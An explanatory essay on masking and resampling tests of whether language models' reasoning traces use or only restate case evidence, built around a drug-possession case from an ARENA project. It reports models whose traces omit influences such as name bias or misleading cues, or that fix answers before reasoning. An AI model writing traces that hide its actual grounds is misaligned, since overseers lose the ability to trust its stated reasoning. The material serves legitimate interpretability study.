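# Do language models' reasoning traces use the evidence in a case or only repeat it? Masking tests and their limits

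## Case evidence, reasoning traces and masking

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token from that distribution, and the model takes the lengthened text as its next input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, calls this process auto-regressive.

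Developers train reasoning models to write at length before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. People can read the trace, but the model also uses it as input, since each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to working memory because information moves through a fixed stack of layers in only one direction as the model produces each token. A result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes something down and reads it back, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. They also warn that a trace is an incomplete record, because relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

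When a model is asked about a particular case, such as an indictment or a résumé, much of its reasoning trace repeats the facts of the case. A repeated fact may have contributed to the decision, or the model may have copied it and decided on other grounds, and the trace can look the same either way. Researchers try to distinguish these two possibilities by masking, which means making a piece of text unavailable to the model and measuring what changes after it.

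### The Brooks case

JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz worked with 92 synthetic criminal cases during a five-day project at ARENA 7.0, a training course in AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus generated the cases. In one, the state charges Steven Brooks with possessing cocaine with intent to distribute. Police with a warrant found 47 grams in his apartment, along with paraphernalia that the prosecution links to dealing. In his jurisdiction, possessing more than 28 grams creates a rebuttable presumption, so the court assumes he intended to distribute the cocaine unless he gives it reason to think otherwise. Brooks claims the cocaine was for personal use. He argues that he bought in bulk because his supplier offered a discount, and that after years of use he takes 3 to 4 grams a day.

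The researchers told a model to assist a judge, gave it the indictment, and let it write a trace and then a verdict of "guilty" or "innocent". They chose "innocent" over "not guilty" because it is a single token, so its probability is easier to measure.

Everything in the prompt about Brooks is case evidence. A source fact is one item of that evidence as it appears in the prompt, such as the fact that police found 47 grams. If the trace contains the sentence "he had 47 grams", that sentence is a restatement, because it repeats a source fact and adds nothing. "That is 19 grams over the threshold" is an inference, because no source fact contains the number 19 and the model has to subtract the 28-gram threshold from 47 to get it. (Both sentences are illustrations, not quotations from the published trace.) A judge might care more about the inference that 47 grams would last Brooks roughly 12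 to 16 days at 3 to 4 grams a day, which bears on whether his story about buying in bulk is believable.

Real traces are messier. In the published trace for this case, the model wrote that "the threshold for rebutting the claim of personal use is 28 grams". This is roughly a restatement, but it garbles the law, because Brooks has to rebut the presumption of intent, not the claim of personal use. Later the model wrote that his "high usage and plausible financial situation might support his claim of personal use", which is a hedged inference. The indictment also gives the 47 grams twice, once as what police found and once in comparison with the threshold, so deleting one sentence still leaves the quantity in the prompt.

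### Measuring a change in the text

To see whether masking had an effect, researchers compare probabilities. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million. Researchers therefore use the logarithm of the probability, or log probability, which turns the product into a sum. For those twenty tokens it is 20 × ln 0.5, or about −13.9. A value closer to zero means a more probable sentence.

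Log probability concerns the tokens that are actually on the page. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two entire distributions, including all the tokens the model might have written and didn't. For distributions p and q, Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, gives it as

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. Take only two outcomes, and suppose that with all the evidence in view the model gives "guilty" a probability of 0.8 and "innocent" 0.2, and that after masking it gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is

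0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19.

Swapping p and q gives about 0.22. The measure is not symmetric, so a researcher has to fix which distribution comes first. It also doesn't show whether masking made "guilty" more or less likely. The divergence would again be 0.19 if masking had raised the probability of "guilty" from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of lowering it.

Questions about verdicts need a measure that shows direction. One is verdict leaning, which is how strongly the model favours one verdict if made to answer at a given point in its trace. JeaniceK and colleagues measure it by cutting the trace after a sentence, appending "VERDICT:", and subtracting the model's logit for "guilty" from its logit for "innocent". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of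 the two probabilities. A leaning of +2 therefore means that the model gives "innocent" about 7.4 times the probability of "guilty", and a negative leaning means that it favours "guilty".

Attention is the operation by which a Transformer brings information from earlier tokens into its computation at the current one. Vaswani and colleagues define its output as a weighted sum of vectors, one from each earlier position. Each weight depends on a score for how well that position matches the current one. A researcher can block a position by setting its score to minus infinity before the scores are converted into weights, which makes its weight exactly zero. The weights always add up to one, so if three earlier sentences had total weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, blocking the first would raise the other two to about 0.67 and 0.33. Transformers already block positions this way to keep a token from drawing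 on later tokens.

### Two kinds of masking test

A researcher can mask a sentence by deleting it, replacing it, or blocking attention to it. JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences, which is simple but shifts the position of all the text that follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) blocked attention to a sentence in every layer of the model. This keeps the positions unchanged, but they acknowledge that it gives the model input unlike anything it normally processes.

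Masking tests can also differ in how much they mask. Single removal masks a source fact, or one restatement of it, and leaves the other copies in place. Joint removal masks the source fact and all its restatements together.

The bigger choice is whether to keep the rest of the trace fixed. A fixed-trace test keeps the trace as the model wrote it, masks part of the text, and measures how the probabilities of later sentences change. For Brooks, one could delete the sentence about the 47 grams from the indictment, leave the trace unchanged, and check whether "that is 19 grams over the threshold" becomes less probable. Bogdan and colleagues do this for every pair of sentences in a trace, averaging the log of the KL divergence over the tokens of the later sentence. This gives each earlier sentence an attribution score for its influence on each later one. The test takes little compute because the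 model generates nothing new. Its weakness is that it scores sentences the model might never have written if the fact had been missing from the start.

In a regeneration test, researchers change the prompt or the trace and have the model write the rest again. Because the software draws tokens at random, one new trace proves little, so Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations for each sentence they test. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is inadequate for causal claims because it is one draw from the distribution of traces the model could have produced for the same prompt. To run a regeneration test on Brooks, a researcher would remove the quantity from the indictment, generate 100 new traces, and compare the share of guilty verdicts with the share under the full indictment.

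These tests measure different effects, and the terms for them come from the study of causation. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes the total effect of one variable on another as what a controlled experiment measures when it sets the cause from outside and lets everything else respond. The direct effect is the part that remains when all the factors in between stay fixed. In one of his examples, doctors suspect that a birth-control pill causes thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the pill's total effect combines a possible harm with the protection that comes from fewer pregnancies, while its direct effect excludes that protection.

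The direct effect of a source fact on the verdict is its influence that does not pass through the sentences the model writes in between. The total effect also includes the influence that passes through those sentences. If the model reads "47 grams" in the indictment, writes "he had 47 grams", works out from its own sentence that Brooks is over the threshold, and then writes "guilty", the quantity has affected the verdict through the trace. A regeneration test captures this indirect effect. A fixed-trace test that masks only the indictment keeps the intermediate sentences in place and is meant to measure only the direct effect.

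The size of a direct effect depends on what is held fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when he receives a certain drug, which works for him only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if his aspirin is held at zero, the amount he takes without the drug, but it does have one if his aspirin is held at a normal dose. Restatements cause a similar problem, because a source fact can appear to have no effect when the text held fixed contains a copy of it.

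Information in a prompt influences language models' answers both directly and through the reasoning trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimates the two effects for multiple-choice questions whose prompts contain a hint at the answer. The direct effect was typically larger when the hint was in the question's metadata, but more of the influence generally passed through the trace when the hint took the form of black squares. It would therefore be unsafe to assume which route the evidence in a court case takes.

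### What "using" a fact could mean

Suppose someone edits the indictment so that police found 20 grams, which is below the threshold. Then the fact could matter in any of these ways:

- The fact changes the verdict. Over many runs the model convicts Brooks less often, or its verdict leaning moves towards "innocent".
- The fact changes an intermediate inference. The model stops writing that Brooks is over the threshold and perhaps notes that the presumption does not apply, whether or not the verdict moves.
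- The fact is only copied. "He had 47 grams" becomes "he had 20 grams", and the rest of the trace and the verdict stay as they were.

Changing the verdict and changing an inference both count as genuine use, and either can happen without the other. The paraphernalia might be enough for the model to convict Brooks whatever the amount, in which case the amount could alter several inferences without changing the verdict. A fact can also change the verdict without appearing in any inference that a reader could find. Copying is harder to classify because the model may use the copy later in the trace, but a copy from which nothing follows is not use in either sense. Such a copy still raises the score in a fixed-trace test, because the model is less likely to write that number without the source fact. A high score should therefore be checked to see which sentences produced it, and JeaniceK and colleagues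 found that they were mainly restatements.

People who read a trace to check a decision hope that it is faithful. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) define faithfulness as whether the stated reasoning reflects the underlying decision process. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity at the last token before the trace begins, and conclude that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they write any reasoning. If a model did this in the Brooks case, its trace could list every fact correctly and a judge could still learn little from it about why the model convicted him.

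A trace can also leave out information that influenced the model's answer. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, giving it the same résumé under names that were stereotypically female or male and Black or white. Such names can bias a model's decisions, but models almost never mention this influence in their traces. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines 40 traces in which a model answered a medical question as a misleading cue suggested, without mentioning the cue.

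Suppose the model finds Brooks guilty, and a laboratory then reweighs the cocaine at 25 grams, so the presumption of intent no longer applies. The judge should disregard the verdict if the model based it on the quantity, but the verdict might stand if the model based it on the paraphernalia. The model could have written "he had 47 grams" in its trace in either case, so those words don't show which evidence it used.

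## What sentence masking showed in simulated court cases

The methods that JeaniceK and colleagues applied to court cases come from research on mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues wanted to know which sentences in a written solution most influence the rest of it, and they called these sentences "thought anchors". They worked with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1. They needed problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, so they ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition mathematics, and picked 10 hard ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they generated one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

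### Three ways to score a sentence

In their regeneration test, called resampling, the researchers cut the trace just before a sentence and have the model write the rest again. They compare 100 of these continuations with 100 that keep the original sentence. The KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers measures how much the sentence affects the answer.

The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, though, and swapping a sentence for its near-copy reveals nothing about its importance. The researchers therefore use a second model to turn each sentence into a vector, and keep only the continuations in which the new sentence's vector is sufficiently unlike the original's (a cosine similarity below 0.8, the median in their data). If A is the final answer when the original sentence S is present, and A′ is the final answer when a different sentence T takes its place,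 the score is

importance(S) = D( p(A′ | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(A) ).

They call it counterfactual importance. The estimate becomes unreliable when few replacements differ from the original, because it is then based on only a few continuations.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so the answer must be 20. That is wrong, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. At sentence 13 the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer, 19. Sentence 13 contains no calculation, yet it had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. When the model wrote something else at that point, such as the binary form of the first digit, it often went on to the wrong answer.

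In the 20 traces, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt typically had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

Resampling can still underestimate a sentence's influence, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues addressed this with a stricter measure, based only on continuations in which that idea never appears.

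The second measure uses attention. Each layer of a Transformer contains many attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. For every head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between tokens to get a weight for each pair of sentences. They calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention fairly evenly, but some directed much of it to a few sentences. They identified these "receiver heads" by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far above the rest.

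Receiver heads appear to be a real feature of the model. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half, and the heads with the highest kurtosis tended to concentrate their attention on the same sentences. When the researchers disabled 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of all the heads in the model, accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 64% to 28%, compared with 37% when they disabled the same number of other heads, matched by layer. Disabling 128 heads from either group made no significant difference. The scores should be read with some caution because they also depend on a sentence's place in the trace, since later sentences compete with more predecessors for attention.

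Attention weights show which text a model attends to, but that text may not affect its output. The third measure is therefore the fixed-trace test already described, in which researchers block attention to one sentence and score the change in each later one. The scores for all pairs of sentences form a matrix. Blocking aims to isolate a sentence's direct effect, whereas resampling captures its total effect.

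### How far to trust the blocking scores

Bogdan and colleagues compared blocking with resampling because blocking rests on assumptions that resampling avoids. They used the resampled traces to estimate how much each sentence raises or lowers the chance that a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appears. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in a book's page numbers raised by 0.39 the chance of a later sentence that starts counting them.

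The resampling matrix and the blocking matrix had a mean rank correlation of 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. Among sentences fewer than five apart, the mean rose to 0.34. The researchers consider these values substantial because the two methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. This is a fair defence of the method on average, but it gives much less reason to trust the score of any single pair, especially a distant one. In a trace of 144 sentences, only about 5% of all pairs are fewer than five apart, so the overall figure of 0.20 mostly describes distant pairs, which matter most when testing whether a fact from the start of a case shaped the conclusion.

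Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, give another reason for caution. They split traces into small steps and labelled how each step draws on earlier ones, such as by inferring something from them, restating them or checking them. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on 31 traces, and language models then annotated 1,260 more. If blocking detects logical dependence, it should give high scores to the pairs of steps that the annotations connect. For QwQ-32B's traces on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the scores predicted these connections better than random guessing, but not significantly better than assuming that each step depends on the few steps immediately before it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the distance between steps accounts for most of the apparent success.

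The annotations record what a reader would say a step depends on, but the model may compute the step in some other way. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the blocking scores are wrong, but a high score isn't enough evidence that one sentence follows from another.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge two limits that apply to the court cases. First, a sentence may be overdetermined, meaning that several earlier sentences would each have been enough to produce it, so masking one of them changes little. Second, blocking attention to a sentence gives the model unfamiliar input. In later work, Macar and colleagues found that unnatural changes to a trace, such as inserting a sentence written by hand, had smaller effects than replacements the model wrote itself. They suggest that an unnatural change triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites the altered step. Macar and colleagues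 edited text rather than blocking attention, but blocking a sentence is also an unnatural change.

### The court cases and the models

JeaniceK and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of their 92 synthetic cases and called a case ambiguous if between three and seven of the ten verdicts were "innocent". Eighteen cases qualified, and most of the analysis concerns those. The label is approximate, because a case on which the model was equally likely to give either verdict would still fall outside that range about 11% of the time.

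The three members of the team divided the work, and they used different models.

| Analysis | Model | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 18 ambiguous cases, 100 continuations |
| Resampling, smaller repeat | Qwen 1.5B | 5 cases, 10 continuations |
| Attention compared with importance | Qwen 1.5B in the published example | Brooks case shown |
| Masking sentences | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Brooks case shown |
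| Receiver heads | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Averages over cases, Brooks case shown |
| Verdict leaning and probes | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Probes trained on 16 cases |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All of these models are small by current standards, and the masking results come from one with 8 billion parameters. The project took five days and has not been peer reviewed, although it won the ARENA programme's award for best project. It is useful because it applied an existing method to a new kind of task and candidly reported the problems it ran into, but it can't establish how language models in general treat evidence.

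The choice of cases matters too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers tampered with a model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions and checked whether its answer changed to match. The model still answered correctly on questions that were easy for it, but on hard ones it tended to follow the written reasoning even when that was wrong. Difficulty accounted for almost all of the explained variation, although the pattern was less steep in a distilled R1 model. Cases with split verdicts are probably among the harder ones for the model, so its verdict is likely to depend more on the trace in the 18 ambiguous cases than in the other 74. The Brooks case might be easy for a stronger model, whose verdict would then depend less on the trace.

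The team deleted sentences instead of blocking attention to them. If no later token could attend to a sentence in any layer, the effect would be the same as deleting it, except that the text after it would keep its original positions.

### Masking sentences in the trace

The researchers began by masking the trace itself, deleting one sentence at a time and scoring the effect on every later sentence. The strongest effects were on the next sentence, and they appear in the matrix as a bright line just beside the diagonal. The researchers expected this, and it fits what Lee and colleagues found about distance.

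Masking also had some strong effects over longer distances. In the Brooks trace, masking sentence 3 had a notable effect on sentence 19. Sentence 3 gives the prosecution's point that Brooks exceeds the 28-gram threshold, and sentence 19 gives its point that the amount is above the threshold and the paraphernalia suggests distribution. One could interpret this as the model using a legal premise sixteen sentences after stating it.

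The researchers suggested that repeated wording could explain this link. Both sentences begin with "The prosecution says" and contain "the threshold". Language models have attention heads that continue a repeated phrase by copying what followed it before, so masking the earlier phrase could make the later one less predictable even if the model didn't use the earlier phrase's content. The researchers also suspected this of several other long-range links.

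The scoring formula makes this suspicion more serious. It averages the logarithm of the divergence over all the tokens in a sentence, so many small changes can outweigh one large change. In an invented example, masking some irrelevant text produces a divergence of 0.01 at each token of a ten-token sentence. If masking a stock phrase doubles the divergence at all ten tokens, the score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. If masking a decisive fact raises the divergence a hundredfold at one token, such as a key number, and leaves the other nine unchanged, the score rises by only ln 100 / 10, or about 0.46, so the stock phrase scores higher than the fact.

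Sentence 19 may still depend on the content of sentence 3, since sentence 3 says that Brooks exceeds the threshold and sentence 19 repeats the claim. To separate content from wording, one could rewrite sentence 3 in entirely different words and test whether masking it still has the same effect.

The team also linked high-scoring pairs into chains, with a penalty for links between neighbours. In the Brooks trace, this produced a chain of sentences 3, 17, 18, 19, 24, 25 and 26. The chain runs from the threshold to the question of whether 47 grams with the paraphernalia shows intent, then to the arguments of both sides, the lack of evidence of actual sales, and finally the model's leaning towards "innocent". The researchers found it fairly coherent, if repetitive. This coherence is weak evidence that the method had found the real line of reasoning, because four of the six links join neighbouring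 sentences despite the penalty, and almost any selection of sentences from an orderly trace will read sensibly in order. A comparison with randomly chosen chains would have helped.

### Masking sentences in the indictment

The team then masked the case evidence. They deleted one sentence of the indictment at a time, kept the model's trace unchanged, and scored the effect on every sentence in the trace. If the model had drawn inferences from the evidence, one might expect masking the quantity of cocaine to affect the sentences that weigh Brooks's explanation.

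The strong effects again formed an approximate diagonal, but for a different reason. Near the start of its trace, the model restated the facts of the case in roughly the same order as the indictment. Masking a source fact mostly affected the sentence that restated it, so the strong effects fell along a diagonal. A few source facts seemed to affect sentences much later in the trace, but the researchers found that those sentences were restating the same facts again.

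They took this to suggest that the model repeats the evidence more than it transforms it, "at least early in the trace". They wrote that they would probably have to mask a fact along with its restatements, removing it from the context entirely, to uncover the inferences. They did not have time to try this.

Without that joint removal, the result can't show whether the model only copied the quantity or also worked from its copy. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models on simpler material, counting items in a long text, and found that they worked from what they had written. Once the model had written a trace, its final answer depended on the trace, and blocking its access to the items in the prompt did not change its accuracy. The prompt still mattered, because the model had built the trace from it.

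The finding also rests on inspecting a heat map. The team did not label each sentence in the traces as a restatement or an inference and then compare average scores, so there is no figure for how much stronger the effect on restatements was. There is also no count of the inferences in the traces. If there were few, restatements would dominate the map even if the model had used the evidence carefully in those inferences.

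### Influential facts and changing verdicts

Other parts of the project make the echo interpretation harder to accept. When the researchers resampled sentences and looked at the verdicts, the most influential sentences were generally those that retrieved facts. In mathematics, sentences that planned or expressed doubt had been the most influential. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads to find influential sentences in the traces of another distilled R1 model, and it also reports that many of them planned or reflected on the reasoning without adding facts or computations. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that the task explains the difference, because a mathematical problem requires a sequence of steps, while a judgment about a case has to bring many facts together.

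Replacing some sentences shifted the results by 40 to 100 percentage points from the baseline, while replacing others had almost no effect. With 100 continuations per sentence, as in the original method, the difference between two shares has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so a 40-point shift is hard to attribute to chance. In the repeat with Qwen 1.5B and only 10 continuations, the standard error can reach 22 points, and a 40-point shift could easily occur by chance somewhere in a long trace.

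This counts against the view that restatements have no effect. The indictment was still in the prompt when the researchers replaced a sentence in the trace, so the same fact was still available to the model. If replacing a restatement still changed the verdict, then stating the fact at that point in the trace affected the outcome.

But the labels leave some doubt about whether these sentences were restatements. The team used the eight categories from the mathematics research, in which "fact retrieval" covers recalled facts, formulas and details of the problem. That category includes both a sentence that repeats the 47 grams and one that recalls a point of law from the model's training. The scheme by Lee and colleagues has separate labels for restatements and for knowledge that the model brings to the task. No one knows how the influential sentences in the court cases would divide between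 the two.

The models also spent much of their traces retrieving facts, so many of the influential sentences would be fact retrieval even if every type of sentence were equally likely to be influential. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the average importance of each category. The court-case researchers instead describe which category the influential sentences generally belonged to, which is less informative.

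The model's leaning towards a verdict also followed the evidence. The team recorded it after every sentence of the trace, and it moved back and forth as the model considered different facts. In the Brooks case, it jumped towards "guilty" after a sentence about the large quantity and the paraphernalia. The next sentence gave Brooks's explanation that he used the scale for his diet and the bags for food, and the leaning returned to about neutral. In some cases the favoured verdict changed partway through, and the leaning shifted meaningfully even in the last few sentences. The researchers take this to suggest that, in at least some cases, the model genuinely deliberated rather than deciding early and adding a justification afterwards.

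The swings show that the text of the trace affects the verdict the model would give at that moment. It is less clear whether the model is weighing the evidence, because a model that only followed the tone of its latest sentence would also move towards "guilty" after a damaging sentence and back after an exculpatory one.

Bogdan and colleagues had already tested this kind of interruption on mathematics and found a problem with it. If the correct answer depends on a calculation that the model always carries out near the end, forcing an answer before then makes every earlier sentence look useless, including the one that led to the calculation. Their forced answers missed the importance of sentence 13 in the problem about binary digits, and across the traces they gave the highest scores to calculations rather than plans. An earlier sentence could therefore have made a late swing in the Brooks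 case almost inevitable.

The team trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to test whether that activity showed which verdict the model was leaning towards. The best kind of probe predicted the favoured verdict for up to 95% of sentences in cases not used to train it, but results on other kinds of judgment were mixed to poor.

### Attention as a guide to influence

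In the court cases, attention matched causal importance poorly, so it was not a reliable shortcut for finding the evidence the model used. Recent sentences received the most attention whether or not they mattered, and most of the thought anchors received less than average. The correlation between attention and importance under resampling was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The verdict sentence did not clearly attend more to the thought anchors than to other sentences, except in some examples that the researchers call cherry-picked.

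The researchers could not tell whether attention and influence really diverge or whether they had too little data. Averaging attention over every token in a sentence may also have hidden strong attention to one important word, such as a quantity. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) suggests that attention and influence can diverge. When models reasoned before counting letters, they came to use all the letters almost equally, yet the final answer's attention to the original letters remained concentrated at the two ends of the sequence. The models had written intermediate counts in their traces and could read those instead. Low attention to a sentence in an indictment would likewise be poor evidence that the model had ignored it.

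R1-Distill-Llama-8B had receiver heads when it reasoned about the court cases, mostly in its later layers. The researchers consider this consistent with the mathematical results and suggest that it is a general feature of the architecture. But when Bogdan and colleagues tested the same model on mathematics, they did not find more receiver heads in its later layers. They had found more in the later layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The heads therefore appear on both tasks, but it is less clear which layers they are concentrated in.

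JeaniceK and colleagues also noticed, without calculating the overlap, that sentences with high scores on one measure rarely had high scores on another. They contrast this with the "high" correlations in the mathematics research, but those were 0.20 between blocking and resampling and 0.22 between receiver-head attention and resampling, close to the 0.23 they call weak in their own data. Two measures that correlate at 0.2 will often give their highest scores to different sentences, so the lack of overlap differs little from the mathematics results.

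The disagreement is even harder to interpret because the results came from different models, each of which wrote its own traces. The masking results, which suggested that traces only repeat the evidence, came from the 8-billion-parameter model. The main resampling results, in which facts were influential, came from the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have repeated the evidence but made little use of it, while the larger one relied on what it repeated. Alternatively, both models may have done the same thing, and the two tests measured different parts of it. Running both tests on the same traces from one model would help distinguish these explanations.

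## The case that traces mostly repeat the evidence

A sceptic would not be surprised by the near-diagonal pattern from the court cases. On this view, a model repeats the facts of a case because text in its context is easy to reproduce, and it reaches its verdict in some other way. The sceptic needs separate evidence for two claims, that copying alone can produce the strong links between sentences seen in masking tests, and that a model's answer often doesn't depend on what its trace contains.

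### Copying by matching patterns

Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated phrases. In the simplest case, a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. A head in a later layer then finds an earlier position whose previous token matches the one the model has just written, and raises the probability of the token at that position. Suppose the indictment contains "police found 47 grams" and the model has just written "police found" in its trace. The later head finds "47", which follows "found" in the indictment, and makes it a likely next token. This copying is enough to give that sentence of the indictment a high score in a fixed-trace test, even though it involves no comparison of 47 with the legal threshold.

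*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attention heads that seem to handle facts do more than control copying. The researchers gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B prompts that contained a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence. One prompt contained the false statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeated the sentence up to the last word. They included only questions that the models answered correctly without the false statement. With it, GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 prompts and mostly copied the falsehood.

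Earlier researchers had found heads that push a model towards the true answer, and one group had suggested that these heads suppress falsehoods. When Campregher and colleagues made two such heads in GPT-2 attend ten times as strongly to the false word, the number of true answers rose to 5,274. They then replaced the false statement with a true one, so that copying would give the right answer. Strengthening the same heads now reduced accuracy, and GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false.

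The experiments also support the suspicion that repeated wording explains some of the long-range links in the Brooks trace. GPT-2 gave the true answer 10 times in 10,000 when both sentences in a prompt used a "Many people know" construction, and 1,928 times when the second sentence had a plainer structure. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching structures strengthen copying.

Even the apparent recall of facts was partly copying. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the true answer, much as a product's name can include the name of its maker. When the two heads were strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of those prompts but only 23% of the others.

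Both models are old and small, and neither was writing a reasoning trace. The results show that a model can copy wording whether or not it is true, but they don't measure how much of a trace is copied. Traces do contain repeated wording. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes R1 getting stuck on comparative illusions, which are sentences like "more people have been to Russia than I have" that sound fine until one tries to say what they mean. The model went back and forth between answers and repeated exact phrases, but these were its own words, not the evidence in a case.

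### Changing the trace without changing the answer

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's conclusion is settled before it writes out its reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on which its traces averaged only four sentences. In their early-answering test, they cut each trace off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. The trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

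In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its trace. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. The researchers suspected that a more capable model needs its trace less because it can already predict the answer. They acknowledged that they had no independent way to know how the model really reasoned.

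More recent models still show this behaviour some of the time. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini tested eleven frontier models by corrupting a step of their reasoning with an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact or a deletion. In roughly a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. That is a substantial failure rate for anyone who relies on traces, although most trials did not show the failure.

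*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports much more extreme results. The researchers asked 16 models to think step by step, split each response into sentences, and removed one sentence at a time before asking for the answer again. They call the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer "necessity". They also showed the model each sentence alone, and call the share that is enough to recover the answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

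necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

so a trace scores highly only if many of its sentences matter and few are enough on their own.

When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, removing a sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time, compared with 9% on school mathematics problems. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, the figure was 88% on both tasks. The researchers also compared accuracy with and without a trace. They call a trace "decorative" if it improves accuracy by no more than 20 percentage points and its necessity is 20% or lower. DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on film reviews were decorative and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point.

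They call a trace "scaffolding" if its necessity is equally low but it improves accuracy by more than 20 points. Kimi-K2.5's traces on mathematics raised its accuracy by 94 points, yet removing a sentence changed the answer only 1% of the time. Low necessity therefore can't show that a trace is useless.

The results also differ sharply between models, so a sceptic can't assume that a finding about GPT-5.4 applies to the model that judged Brooks. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which produced the main resampling results in the court cases, was among the 16. When it sorted news articles by topic, removing a sentence changed its answer 84% of the time. The researchers attribute high necessity to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained this model on R1's output instead.

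However, some of the high figures may be artefacts. The software that extracted answers on the news task initially misread many of Claude Opus's responses, giving it an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. After the researchers corrected the software, its accuracy rose to 86% and its necessity fell to 3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published figures on the same task are 36% and 76%, similar to Claude's before the correction. The 70-billion-parameter R1 model had an accuracy of 78%, so its result is less suspicious.

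*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) likewise reports that only a small subset of the steps in mathematical reasoning traces influences the answer. These steps are mixed in with the others, so a reader can't skip to the useful part of the trace. The researchers describe their method as approximate and say it may miss some causal pathways. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, warns in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that traces "may not be linked to the final output".

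### Overwriting the whole trace

Tests that change one sentence leave the rest of the trace available to the model. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) intervened on the whole trace at once. They ran a model on a question with a written trace and again without one. They then replaced the model's internal activity at the trace's positions in the first run with activity from the second. If the answer depends on the trace, this should make the answer less probable.

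Any such interference might disturb the model, so they made a comparable substitution at randomly chosen positions outside the trace. If Δ_trace and Δ_control are the resulting drops in the log probability of the answer, with any increase counted as zero, their measure of the trace's influence is

max(0, Δ_trace − Δ_control) / (Δ_trace + Δ_control).

Drops of 3 and 1 give a score of 0.5. A score of zero is supposed to mean that the answer bypasses the trace.

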